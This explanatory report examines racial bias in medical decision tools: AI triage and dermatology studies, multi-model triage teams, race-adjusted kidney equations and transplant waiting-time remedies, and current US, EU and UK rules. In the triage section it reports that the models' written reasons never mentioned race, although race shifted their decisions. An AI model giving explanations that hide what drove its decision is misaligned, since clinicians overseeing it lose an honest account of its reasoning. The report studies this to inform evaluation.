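If the alternative is the same primary care doctor without help, the case for using the tool is fairly strong. Doctors' diagnostic accuracy for patients with dark skin rose by about 5 points, and withdrawing the tool to keep the gap between skin tones small would leave both groups worse off. The model's mistakes also did little harm. When it was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with its suggestion less than 2% of the time.

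The case for the AI is weaker if the alternative is a dermatologist. Dermatologists without AI were 5 points more accurate than primary care doctors with it. The primary care doctors said they would refer 28% of cases to a dermatologist, and they were 4.4 points more likely to refer a patient with dark skin. If the AI's suggestion made them confident enough to skip the referral, patients with dark skin could lose a safeguard they currently use more than other patients do. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because doctors answered the referral question before they saw the suggestion.

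Accuracy also counts a missed lymphoma the same as a missed case of pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up on its own. With the AI, dermatologists recognised 26% of the lymphomas instead of 18%, but a patient benefits only if the right tests and treatment follow. Both kinds of doctor were less likely to ask for a biopsy when a photograph showed this lymphoma on dark skin. A clinic that adopts such a tool should therefore track referrals, biopsies and treatment as well as diagnoses.

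None of these figures is a result for a racial group, because people of one race vary widely in skin tone and people of different races can have the same tone. The researchers sorted the photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that this scale classifies how skin reacts to light and does not measure its colour. To work out the effect on each racial group, a clinic would also need to record its patients' race.

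The model's similar accuracy across skin tones was also unusual. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that AI systems tended to be more accurate on lighter skin. With a typical system, patients with dark skin could have both a less accurate model and a doctor who is less able to judge its suggestions.

### A trial with a Black and a white patient

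A later trial found that AI advice improved doctors' answers about equally for a white and a Black patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

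The trial was too small to rule out a gap like the one in the skin experiment. Each group of 25 doctors gave 100 answers, so a 5-point difference would be five answers. Race and sex also changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It used one case of chest pain, which provides little evidence about other illnesses.

For the first two questions, all the doctors received the same prewritten advice. This was a sensible way to test how doctors respond to advice about different patients, but it doesn't test whether the model's advice changes when its input includes the patient's race, which could also make care unequal.

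### Changing one word in a patient's record

Emergency department staff have to decide quickly who needs care first, a process called triage. Language models could help. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing and when patients differed from those in the training data.

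Researchers use paired tests to find out whether race affects a model's advice. They make copies of one record that differ only in the patient's stated race, so that "a 47-year-old male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male" in one copy and "a 47-year-old White male" in another, and compare the model's answers. Real Black and White patients may differ in how ill they are when they arrive, but the copies have identical symptoms and histories, so those cannot explain a difference in the answers.

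Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so a single difference between the Black and White versions of a patient record may be chance. Researchers therefore test many records several times and compare how often each version gets the more urgent level. If race had no effect, the two versions would get it about equally often.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, as described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients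 described as having a high income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns were consistent across all nine models.

### Teams of models

Omar and colleagues tested models one at a time, but developers increasingly combine several in a team that discusses a case before deciding. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion removes racial differences, using 120 real emergency cases and five models whose weights anyone can download. Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final call to the model turned the results into one decision.

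The researchers compared four arrangements. In the first, each copy could read the answers of all the others. In the second, each could read those of its two neighbours in a ring, and in the third, only those of the copy before it in a chain. In the fourth, one central copy could read all the others' answers, and the others could read only its answers. The researchers tested five models in each arrangement and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

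In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black version got more urgent triage on average than the White version, and the other three were ties. The differences were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, depending on the combination. The table averages the four arrangements for each model. The second and third columns use the median of the five first answers.

| Model | Pairs with different levels before discussion | Of these, Black version more urgent | Average gap before discussion | Average gap in final decision |
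|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 105 of 1,440 | 80 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Mistral | 153 of 1,440 | 127 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 117 of 1,440 | 93 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 89 of 1,440 | 63 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Llama | 110 of 1,440 | 99 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The average gap over all 20 combinations was 0.044 of a level, equivalent to the word "Black" moving about 4 in every 100 patients up one level. The 60 runs are weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments because they all used the same 120 cases. Still, the gap was in the same direction in all five models, and that direction matches what Omar and colleagues found. Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every combination. All five models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

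### Why a check on one model can miss what a team does

In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever after a recent procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2, which is more urgent, and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. The team therefore gave the two versions different levels, and someone reading either record would have seen only a unanimous decision.

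Majority voting can make a team's gap larger or smaller than that of a single copy. Suppose each of five copies, deciding independently, has a 60% chance of calling the Black version urgent and a 40% chance of calling the White version urgent. A majority will call them urgent 68% and 32% of the time, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 36. If the chances are 10% and 5%, a majority will call them urgent 0.9% and 0.1% of the time, and the gap nearly disappears. Voting widens the gap in borderline cases and narrows it in clear ones, so the overall effect depends on the team's mix of patients and would not show up in a test of one copy.

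Wang and colleagues conclude that checks on single models cannot show that a team of models is safe. They are right in principle, but their results on race are less dramatic than this conclusion suggests. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. The figure before discussion uses the middle of five first answers, which already works much like a vote, so the comparison measures only the effect of discussion and not the whole change from one model to five. Even so, the gap before discussion was in the same direction in every combination, so a paired test of the separate models would have detected it.

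The paper also reports that the arrangement with the largest gap differed from model to model, but much of this could be chance. Before discussion, Mistral's gap was 0.022 in the ring and 0.086 in the chain, even though the copies had not yet read each other's answers, so the arrangement could not have mattered. That difference is larger than any change the discussion produced.

A result on sex comes closer to showing something that a single-model check would miss. With Qwen3 in the arrangement with a central copy, the first round of discussion changed the difference between men and women in scan recommendations in ten cases, and all ten changes favoured men. The difference was absent from the first answers and the final decisions, so it would not have affected any patient's care. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, but it shows that discussion can introduce a difference between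 the sexes.

### Instructions to be fair

Wang and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which is to tell the models to ignore race. Adding this instruction to the step that produces the final decision changed no gap by more than about 0.02. Deleting the race word at that step did no better, because race had already influenced the triage levels that the model read. When the researchers told every copy to set stereotypes aside, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations. But UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models that Omar and colleagues tested. Hospitals therefore cannot assume an instruction will work with their own model.

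The models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either. In an extra experiment, two of the models had to give reasons for their answers. The Black and White versions received different final triage levels in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 reasons behind those decisions mentioned race.

Deleting the race word before any copy reads the record removes the gap by definition, and in this experiment it hardly changed accuracy. The researchers favour a more complex method, in which the copies read different versions of the patient's record and then discuss the case. When every copy could read all the others, this method cut the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. In the chain, it widened the gap for three of the five models. It was about as accurate as deleting the word, so its extra complexity is hard to justify on these results. The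 researchers suggest it could help when a record reveals race indirectly, but their experiment changed only the explicit word.

### Did either group gain?

A paired test shows a difference in treatment but not which decision was right, so it cannot support the claim that more urgent triage benefits Black patients.

Suppose the word "Black" moves 44 of every 1,000 patients from "can wait" to "see now", and doctors would accept nine needless urgent examinations to give one patient the urgent care they need. If 10 of the 44 need urgent care, the net benefit of moving them is 10 − 34/9, or about +6. If only 2 need it, the net benefit is 2 − 42/9, or about −3. The paired test gives the same result in both cases. Triage also rations care, so a full count would include the patients who wait longer because these 44 went ahead of them.

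Wang and colleagues say that a difference in urgency is not a benefit in either direction, since needless urgency uses up scarce staff and exposes patients to unnecessary tests. For 60 of the cases, they could compare the models' decisions with the triage level recorded in the database. When the models were wrong, they more often chose too low an urgency than too high, and four of the five models were slightly more accurate for the Black version. The White version may therefore have had the worse decision, but the differences were tiny, and a recorded triage level is itself a judgement that may contain bias.

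The models also made errors that affected everyone, averaging 0.7 to 1.0 of a level, at least 15 times the racial gap. A hospital would have good reason to reject these models even if there were no gap.

Passing a paired test does not prove that a model is safe for each group. The care-management algorithm would have passed because it did not use race. The British diabetes model that used ethnicity would have failed, although including ethnicity helped Asian participants. A paired test is best at finding an unexplained effect of a word. It cannot detect a faulty label or distinguish a stereotype from a real difference in risk.

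### The data that would settle it

A paired test is more informative when it includes a reference answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that advises the public directly. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for 60 invented cases, and the researchers varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances. The chatbot recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the study neither found racial bias nor ruled it out.

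The reference answers also showed a problem that affected all groups. In 52% of the tests that described a true emergency, the chatbot told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. These tests covered only two illnesses, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. When a member of the public uses the chatbot directly, there may be no nurse or doctor to catch such an error.

Data on real outcomes would be better still. For each patient, a hospital would need to record the model's advice, what staff did with it and how long the patient waited. Physicians who could see neither the triage level nor the patient's race would need to judge whether the patient needed urgent treatment. Deaths, emergency operations and unplanned return visits would help to show the consequences of a wrong decision. The records would have to cover everyone in the waiting room, including patients whom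 the model moved back in the queue. *AI Triage in Primary Care* notes that studies of telephone and digital triage suggest worse outcomes for ethnic minority groups, but that figures are still sparse.

These outcomes partly depend on the triage decision. A patient who gets early treatment may never become seriously ill, which can make the decision to treat them urgently look unnecessary afterwards. A hospital could solve this problem by using the model on randomly chosen days and ordinary triage on the others, then comparing the results for each racial group. During the trial, staff have to work with the whole system as they would in normal use, including any team of models, because that determines the care patients get.

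Such a trial would have to be large. If 1% of patients in a group get dangerously worse while waiting and the model halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 patients from that group triaged with the model and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Randomising whole days instead of individual patients would raise the number. For smaller racial groups, several hospitals would probably have to run the trial together.

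## A kidney equation and the transplant waiting list: harm that built up over years

The equations that American hospitals used for more than twenty years to estimate kidney function harmed Black patients slowly, because one overestimate could delay several decisions about the same person. A triage error, by contrast, usually does its harm within hours. The equations are short formulas, not machine learning, but they are the best-documented example of how harm to a group can build up and how hard it is to remedy.

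### From a blood test to a place in the queue

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. A healthy adult under 60 has a GFR above 90 mL/min. A patient whose GFR is below 15 will eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Measuring GFR directly takes an injection and several timed urine samples, so doctors normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. When the kidneys filter less, more creatinine stays in the blood. Muscular people also produce more creatinine, so the equations include age and sex, and the older ones also included race.

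*The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a review, gives the simplified form of an equation first published in 1999. With creatinine in mg/dL, it is

GFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 therefore has an estimated GFR of 18.6, or 22.6 if his record lists him as Black. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation used a lower multiplier of 1.159. The multipliers came from data in which Black participants had a higher measured GFR than other participants with the same creatinine. The developers of the 1999 equation attributed this to greater average muscle mass.

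The estimate can affect when a patient starts to gain waiting time for a transplant, and more waiting time generally means an earlier kidney. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, explains the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which governs American transplants. Adults start to gain waiting time once they have registered and have a GFR of 20 or less. Otherwise, their waiting time counts from the day they began dialysis. With the 2009 multiplier, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the same blood test would have produced an estimate of 17.3 (20/1.159) for a non-Black patient.

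### How one patient loses years

Suppose a Black man has a GFR of 30 that falls by 2 each year, and the equation without the race term estimates it correctly. His doctor refers him to a kidney specialist when the estimate reaches 30, and he registers for a transplant when it reaches 20. He needs dialysis when his true GFR reaches 10, and the wait for a kidney is five years.

| Step | Without the race term | With the race term |
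|---|---|---|
| Referral to a specialist | Year 0 | Year 2.1 |
| Waiting time starts | Year 5 | Year 6.4 |
| Kidneys fail | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| Kidney arrives | Year 10 | Year 11.4 |
| Time on dialysis | None | 1.4 years |

This is the mildest case. If the late referral also delays his registration by a year, he spends 2.4 years on dialysis. If he registers only after his kidneys fail, his waiting time starts in year 10 and he spends five years on dialysis. About 41% of patients on haemodialysis survive five years (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*).

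The delay also depends on how fast the disease progresses. A patient whose GFR falls by 1 a year reaches the cut-off 2.7 years late, while one whose GFR falls by 5 a year reaches it less than seven months late.

### Was the higher estimate wrong?

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from the 2009 equation with direct measurements in 311 Black adults with kidney disease. The table gives the average error in mL/min, where a positive number means the estimate was too high.

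| Measured GFR | Error with the race term | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| 20 to 25 | +5.1 | +1.3 |
| 25 to 30 | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| 30 to 35 | +3.7 | −1.3 |
| 35 to 40 | +3.7 | −1.9 |
| 40 to 45 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

The race term made the estimate almost exactly right at a GFR of 40 to 45 and clearly too high near the transplant cut-off. Any imprecise estimate tends to be too high for the sickest patients in a sample and too low for the healthiest, which partly explains why both columns decline. But the race term alone accounts for the gap between the columns at each level.

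Zelnick and colleagues also followed 1,616 Black patients and calculated when each one's estimated GFR would have fallen below 20. The median time from enrolment was 13.9 years with the race term and 12.0 years without it, a delay of 1.9 years. An equation based on cystatin C, a blood protein, gave about the same timing as the race-adjusted equation. This agreement is weak support for the race term, because the cystatin C equation overestimated measured GFR in this sample by even more than the race-adjusted equation did.

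*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* supports the race term with a national survey in which Black Americans had 11% more muscle on average than White Americans. But a population average is a poor guide to someone with advanced kidney disease, who may be frail and have lost much of their muscle.

### Giving the time back

OPTN banned race-based estimates of kidney function from its transplant rules on 27 July 2022. This helped future patients but did not change the start dates of those already on the list. In December 2022, OPTN's board therefore voted to restore lost waiting time. The policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to review their lists, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Two of the hospitals that later evaluated the policy wrongly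 date its announcement to December 2023 in their press releases, Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* and Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*.

To claim waiting time for a Black candidate, a hospital needs an old blood test that gives a GFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or less without it. A test with estimates of 22 and 19 qualifies the patient from the date of the test, but one with estimates of 14 and 11 does not count because both are below 20. The man in the example therefore needs a test taken between year 5 and year 6.4.

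Suppose he had one in year 5.5. If his waiting time began in year 6.4, he gets back 0.9 of the 1.4 years he lost. If it began with dialysis in year 10, he gets 4.5 years, far more than he lost because of the error at the cut-off. This is possible because the policy can backdate waiting time to before registration, which the ordinary rules do not allow for patients who qualify by GFR.

Some members of OPTN's committees objected that late referral happens to patients of every race, so it was unfair to compensate only Black patients for it. Partly in response, OPTN required a test that falls on both sides of 20 depending on the equation used. This requirement ties the credit to the equation, but it can't separate delay caused by the equation from delay caused by late referral, as the 4.5 years show. The credit is still defensible, because the equation may have caused the late referral.

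### Did more Black patients get kidneys?

Rohan Khazanchi led the main evaluation, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that among 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black, hospitals had obtained 21,119 waiting-time modifications by June 2025. The median gain in credited waiting time was 1.7 years, and the total gain was 51,061 years.

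The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy with the trend after it. In its basic form, the model is

rate = a + b × month + c × (1 after the policy, 0 before) + d × months since the policy

Here c is the sudden jump and d is the change in slope. Among Black candidates, the jump was 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 a month. It fell equally fast for everyone else, so Black candidates kept their relative gain. One would expect a levelling off after a one-time credit. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund describes the credit as the repayment of a historical debt.

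The design can't rule out the effects of other events around the same date. The study's data began only a year before the policy, and the ban on race-based estimates came in the middle of that year. The method also works best when a policy takes effect all at once, but this one didn't. After six months, hospitals had completed 6,103 modifications, and only 12 of 232 transplant programmes had reported finishing their reviews (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

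Other analyses mostly support the result. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, found that transplants from deceased donors increased for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races, with no racial difference in the trend in deaths on the waiting list. Simple comparisons call for caution, however. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, reported that after the 2022 ban, the chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates, but rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%.

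### Did anyone else lose?

Although kidneys are scarce, the evaluation found no significant change for candidates of other races. News reports give the estimated change as 0.6 per 1,000, but its confidence interval, −1.8 to 0.7, is centered near −0.6, so the estimate must have been a small fall.

If every additional kidney for a Black candidate had come from a non-Black candidate, non-Black candidates would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings, since there were 2.2 times as many of them. The interval makes a loss that large unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The total supply was also growing, and Li counted 49,296 transplants in the two years before the ban on race-based estimates and 54,621 in the two years after it. White patients received more kidneys than before, although their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Non-Black candidates may therefore have gained less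 than they otherwise would have, without ending up worse off than before.

### Whom the remedy missed

Only about a third of Black candidates got any time back. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports a figure of 32% of listings in the first year. Some of the others had lost no time, but many lacked proof. At Northwestern, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, Obayemi and colleagues traced 274 Black patients whom the national list had identified as candidates for a modification:

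- 109 gained time.
- 104 had no qualifying blood test that the hospital could find.
- 26 had already received a transplant.
- 26 had left the list, and 9 had died.

Jesse Schold, who led the study that Glasgow describes, suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results. If so, the remedy worked least well for people with the least access to care. Some patients have no earlier test to find because they learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* explains.

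The policy did not help people whose doctors never referred them, or who never got onto the list. Waiting time credit also does not undo years of dialysis. Of the patients who received a credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, and some of them would have had one without it.

OPTN tightened the rules in September 2025, as described in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025). Hospitals must now document which records they search and how they confirm each candidate's race, because a Black patient recorded as White on the list would never be considered for added waiting time. They must also tell candidates whether they gained waiting time. The late correction has also led to litigation. In February 2026, a federal judge allowed a Black veteran to sue the United Network for Organ Sharing over his delayed transplant, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network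 for Organ Sharing et al*.

### What removing race can cost

In 2021 a national task force recommended a CKD-EPI equation that researchers had refitted without race instead of simply deleting the multiplier. The refitted equation gives Black patients lower estimates than before and everyone else slightly higher ones, so it spreads the error between the groups. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes, notes that the refitted equation tends to underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others.

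According to a forecast in Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing*, 434,000 more Black adults would be diagnosed with kidney disease and 5.5 million other adults would lose that diagnosis. Some of those who lose it may have the disease and miss early treatment.

Some of the new diagnoses may also be wrong. An, Mokwatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, compared race-free estimates in an American survey. Estimates from creatinine alone put 25% of Black participants and 13% of the others in a worse disease stage than estimates from creatinine and cystatin C together. An and colleagues urge caution in screening people without symptoms. A more reassuring 2026 study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular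 Risk Stratification*, found only a modest increase in kidney disease among people of African ancestry.

There is also evidence that the race-free estimate describes risk more equally. AJMC's *Dual Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment* reports on a study comparing Black patients with others. The gap in their five-year risk of kidney failure was 1.4 percentage points with the race term and 0.37 points without it, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance.

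The most serious objection to removing the race term concerns drug dosing, because a low estimate can lead doctors to reduce a dose or withhold a drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Deleting the race term increased the number who would be refused a drug or given an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The simulation deleted the multiplier from the 2009 equation. This lowers Black patients' estimates more than the refitted equation does, so the simulation probably overstates the current risk. For diabetes drugs, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found a minimal effect among 300 Black patients, with the share ineligible for metformin rising from 8.0% to 8.4%.

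Many pharmacists have been using a much older formula that has no race term and was developed on 249 white men. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations asked them to switch to the 2021 equation, adjusted for body size. For decisions with a narrow margin, it is better to measure cystatin C as well. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that two research teams disagreed about how much accuracy creatinine equations lose without race, but both saw promise in cystatin C.

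### Could an earlier assessment have prevented the harm?

Were and colleagues use this equation to argue that developers should assess a model for each racial group from the start. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The race term delayed care for Black patients.
2. The harm grew for as long as hospitals used it.
3. Later repair returned only part of the loss.
4. Developers could have found the problem at the design stage.

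There is good evidence of a delay, but the equation was one of several causes. Kidney disease also tends to progress faster in Black patients, which leaves them less time to prepare for a transplant. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, a meta-analysis, found that Black patients had 60% lower odds than White patients of receiving a transplant from a living donor. Living donors usually give to someone they know, so waiting time cannot explain much of that gap, and even a perfect equation would have left most of it.

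The harm grew each year as more patients approached the cut-off. The repair was partial because other patients had died or lost the records that could have proved their claim.

The claim about the design stage is the hardest to defend. In 1999 the developers knew that only 197 people in their data, or 12%, were African American (*Comparison of equations for estimating glomerular filtration rate*). They could have measured muscle mass to test whether it explained the difference between racial groups. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* cites a later analysis in which adding body composition to the equation reduced the effect of race from 20% to 3.3%.

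But they could not have known how large the error would be near a GFR of 20 without direct measurements in many Black patients with advanced disease. A routine accuracy check would probably have supported keeping the race term, because the developers had fitted it to make estimates match measured GFR on average. Replacing the term early would therefore have been harder than changing the care-management algorithm's label, for which better data were already available.

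The case is strongest for an assessment after some years of use. The patients Zelnick and colleagues studied enrolled between 2003 and 2008, and researchers first measured their GFR at enrollment. Researchers could therefore have done much of the comparison more than a decade before it was published in 2021.

OPTN, rather than the equation's developers, set the rule that patients could begin accruing waiting time at a GFR of 20. OPTN could have worked out how this rule affected Black patients without any new data, by dividing 20 by the equation's race multiplier. For the older equation the result is 16.5, so a Black patient's estimate before the multiplier had to fall to 16.5 before their wait could begin, while other patients qualified at 20.

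## What the law and regulators require

The transplant network could have found the flaw in its waiting-time rule by dividing one number by another. Whether anyone is legally required to do such a check depends on the country, on who uses the tool and, in the United States, partly on the tool's inputs. The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | Stage | What they must do | Benefit and harm by racial group? |
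|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nondiscrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) | Hospitals, clinicians, insurers | Deployment | Find tools with certain inputs and try to reduce the risk of discrimination | No figures required |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Makers of certified record software | Deployment | Disclose training data, testing and fairness checks | Disclosure only |
| US device review | Device makers | Validation | Show that the device is safe and effective | Accuracy by group, recommended only |
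| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk AI | Data and development | Look for bias in the data and correct it | Checks for bias, no measure of benefit |
| UK equality duty | NHS bodies | Purchase and use | Consider the effect on each group | Consideration, no set figures |

None of these rules obliges anyone to calculate what a model gives and costs each racial group.

### The American rule on decision tools

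Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) has three parts:

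- A health organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or any of the other five characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

The definition covers everything from AI to a triage flowchart, but not tools for billing or scheduling, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024). A model that picks patients for double-booking is therefore outside this section, although Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital.

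The second duty leaves a gap. A hospital worried about race would naturally start with the tools that use race as an input, so it would find the old kidney and lung equations but miss the care-management algorithm, which left race out and still ranked Black patients too low.

The wording partly closes this gap, perhaps by accident. The care-management algorithm used age and sex, which are also on the list, so a hospital would have to identify it anyway. The third duty then covers the risk of any discrimination, not just discrimination based on the characteristic that the tool measures. Read literally, the rule requires a hospital to try to reduce the risk of racial discrimination from any model that uses a patient's age, and nearly all models do. A chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image would probably still fall outside both duties, even though software can identify a patient's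 race from an X-ray.

HHS also expects more than the text requires. According to Crowell & Moring, a hospital that knows or should know that a tool could lead to discrimination should consult public sources or the developer. Since the 2019 study, few hospitals could claim not to know that cost labels carry this risk. But HHS does not require hospitals to obtain the training data, and it declined to prescribe a particular remedy. When it receives a complaint, it may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. All of these factors could favor a hospital that has never compared patients' results by race.

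Focusing on inputs can also encourage the wrong fix. California's attorney general began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022, before the federal rule. In a letter to HHS, the California Department of Justice (2026) reports that some hospitals had removed race or identifying details from their data, but described no check on whether this affected bias. In the British diabetes model, removing ethnicity eliminated more than half of the gain for Asian participants. A hospital could therefore delete race, record the deletion as mitigation and make care worse for one of the groups the rule protects.

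### Is the rule still in force?

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, those parts extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June 2026 notice that the other provisions remain in force.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the duties to identify tools and mitigate risk, but how HHS will enforce those duties is less certain. Shortly before the deadline, the American College of Radiology wrote that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions "less clear". In spring 2026 the HHS civil rights office announced actions on ransomware, disability rights and freedom of conscience. This doesn't show that the office ignores algorithms, because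 press releases are a poor guide to open investigations. But hospitals have little information about what would count as a reasonable effort.

### The rise and fall of the model card

A hospital that buys a model depends on the developer for much of what it knows about the model. Since January 2025, a second federal rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has made some of that information available. ONC is the part of HHS that certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021.

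If certified software includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, its developer must show users a "model card" with 31 items. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HealthLeaders' *The Feds Want to Rollback AI Transparency Rules* (2026) adds that developers must disclose whether they assessed the tool for fairness and bias.

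On that description, a developer could comply by disclosing that it had made no such assessment. Disclosure can still be useful. If the care-management algorithm had come with a card listing cost as the predicted outcome, a hospital could have seen that the label did not match its purpose. But the hospital would still have had to work out how the mismatch affected Black patients.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the cards. It had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had used one, or that the cards had led any hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on local data. In 2024 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now believed these benefits were not appearing. Developers had also complained that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to meet the same standard. Politics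 also played a part, as ONC had originally cited a presidential order on racial equity in support of the cards, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

In a letter his office publicised in March 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected that a presidential order alone cannot justify changing a regulation, and that hospitals do want this information. Many of the hospitals his office questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and said that vendors kept important details secret. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

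Neither side had good evidence on whether the cards worked. Developers had been supplying them for less than a year when ONC proposed to end them, and nobody seems to have studied their use. ONC's argument is strongest for clinicians, who rarely have time to read a model card while treating a patient. But Nonalgorithmic reports that some public commenters pointed out that the main readers are the committees that choose and oversee software. According to Healthcare Dive, the original rule allowed developers to limit access to a small set of users, so low readership among clinicians is weak evidence against the cards. CHAI's survey is no better as evidence for them, because people can call information important and never look at it. Revising the cards, as Bonta suggested, would have been a reasonable next step.

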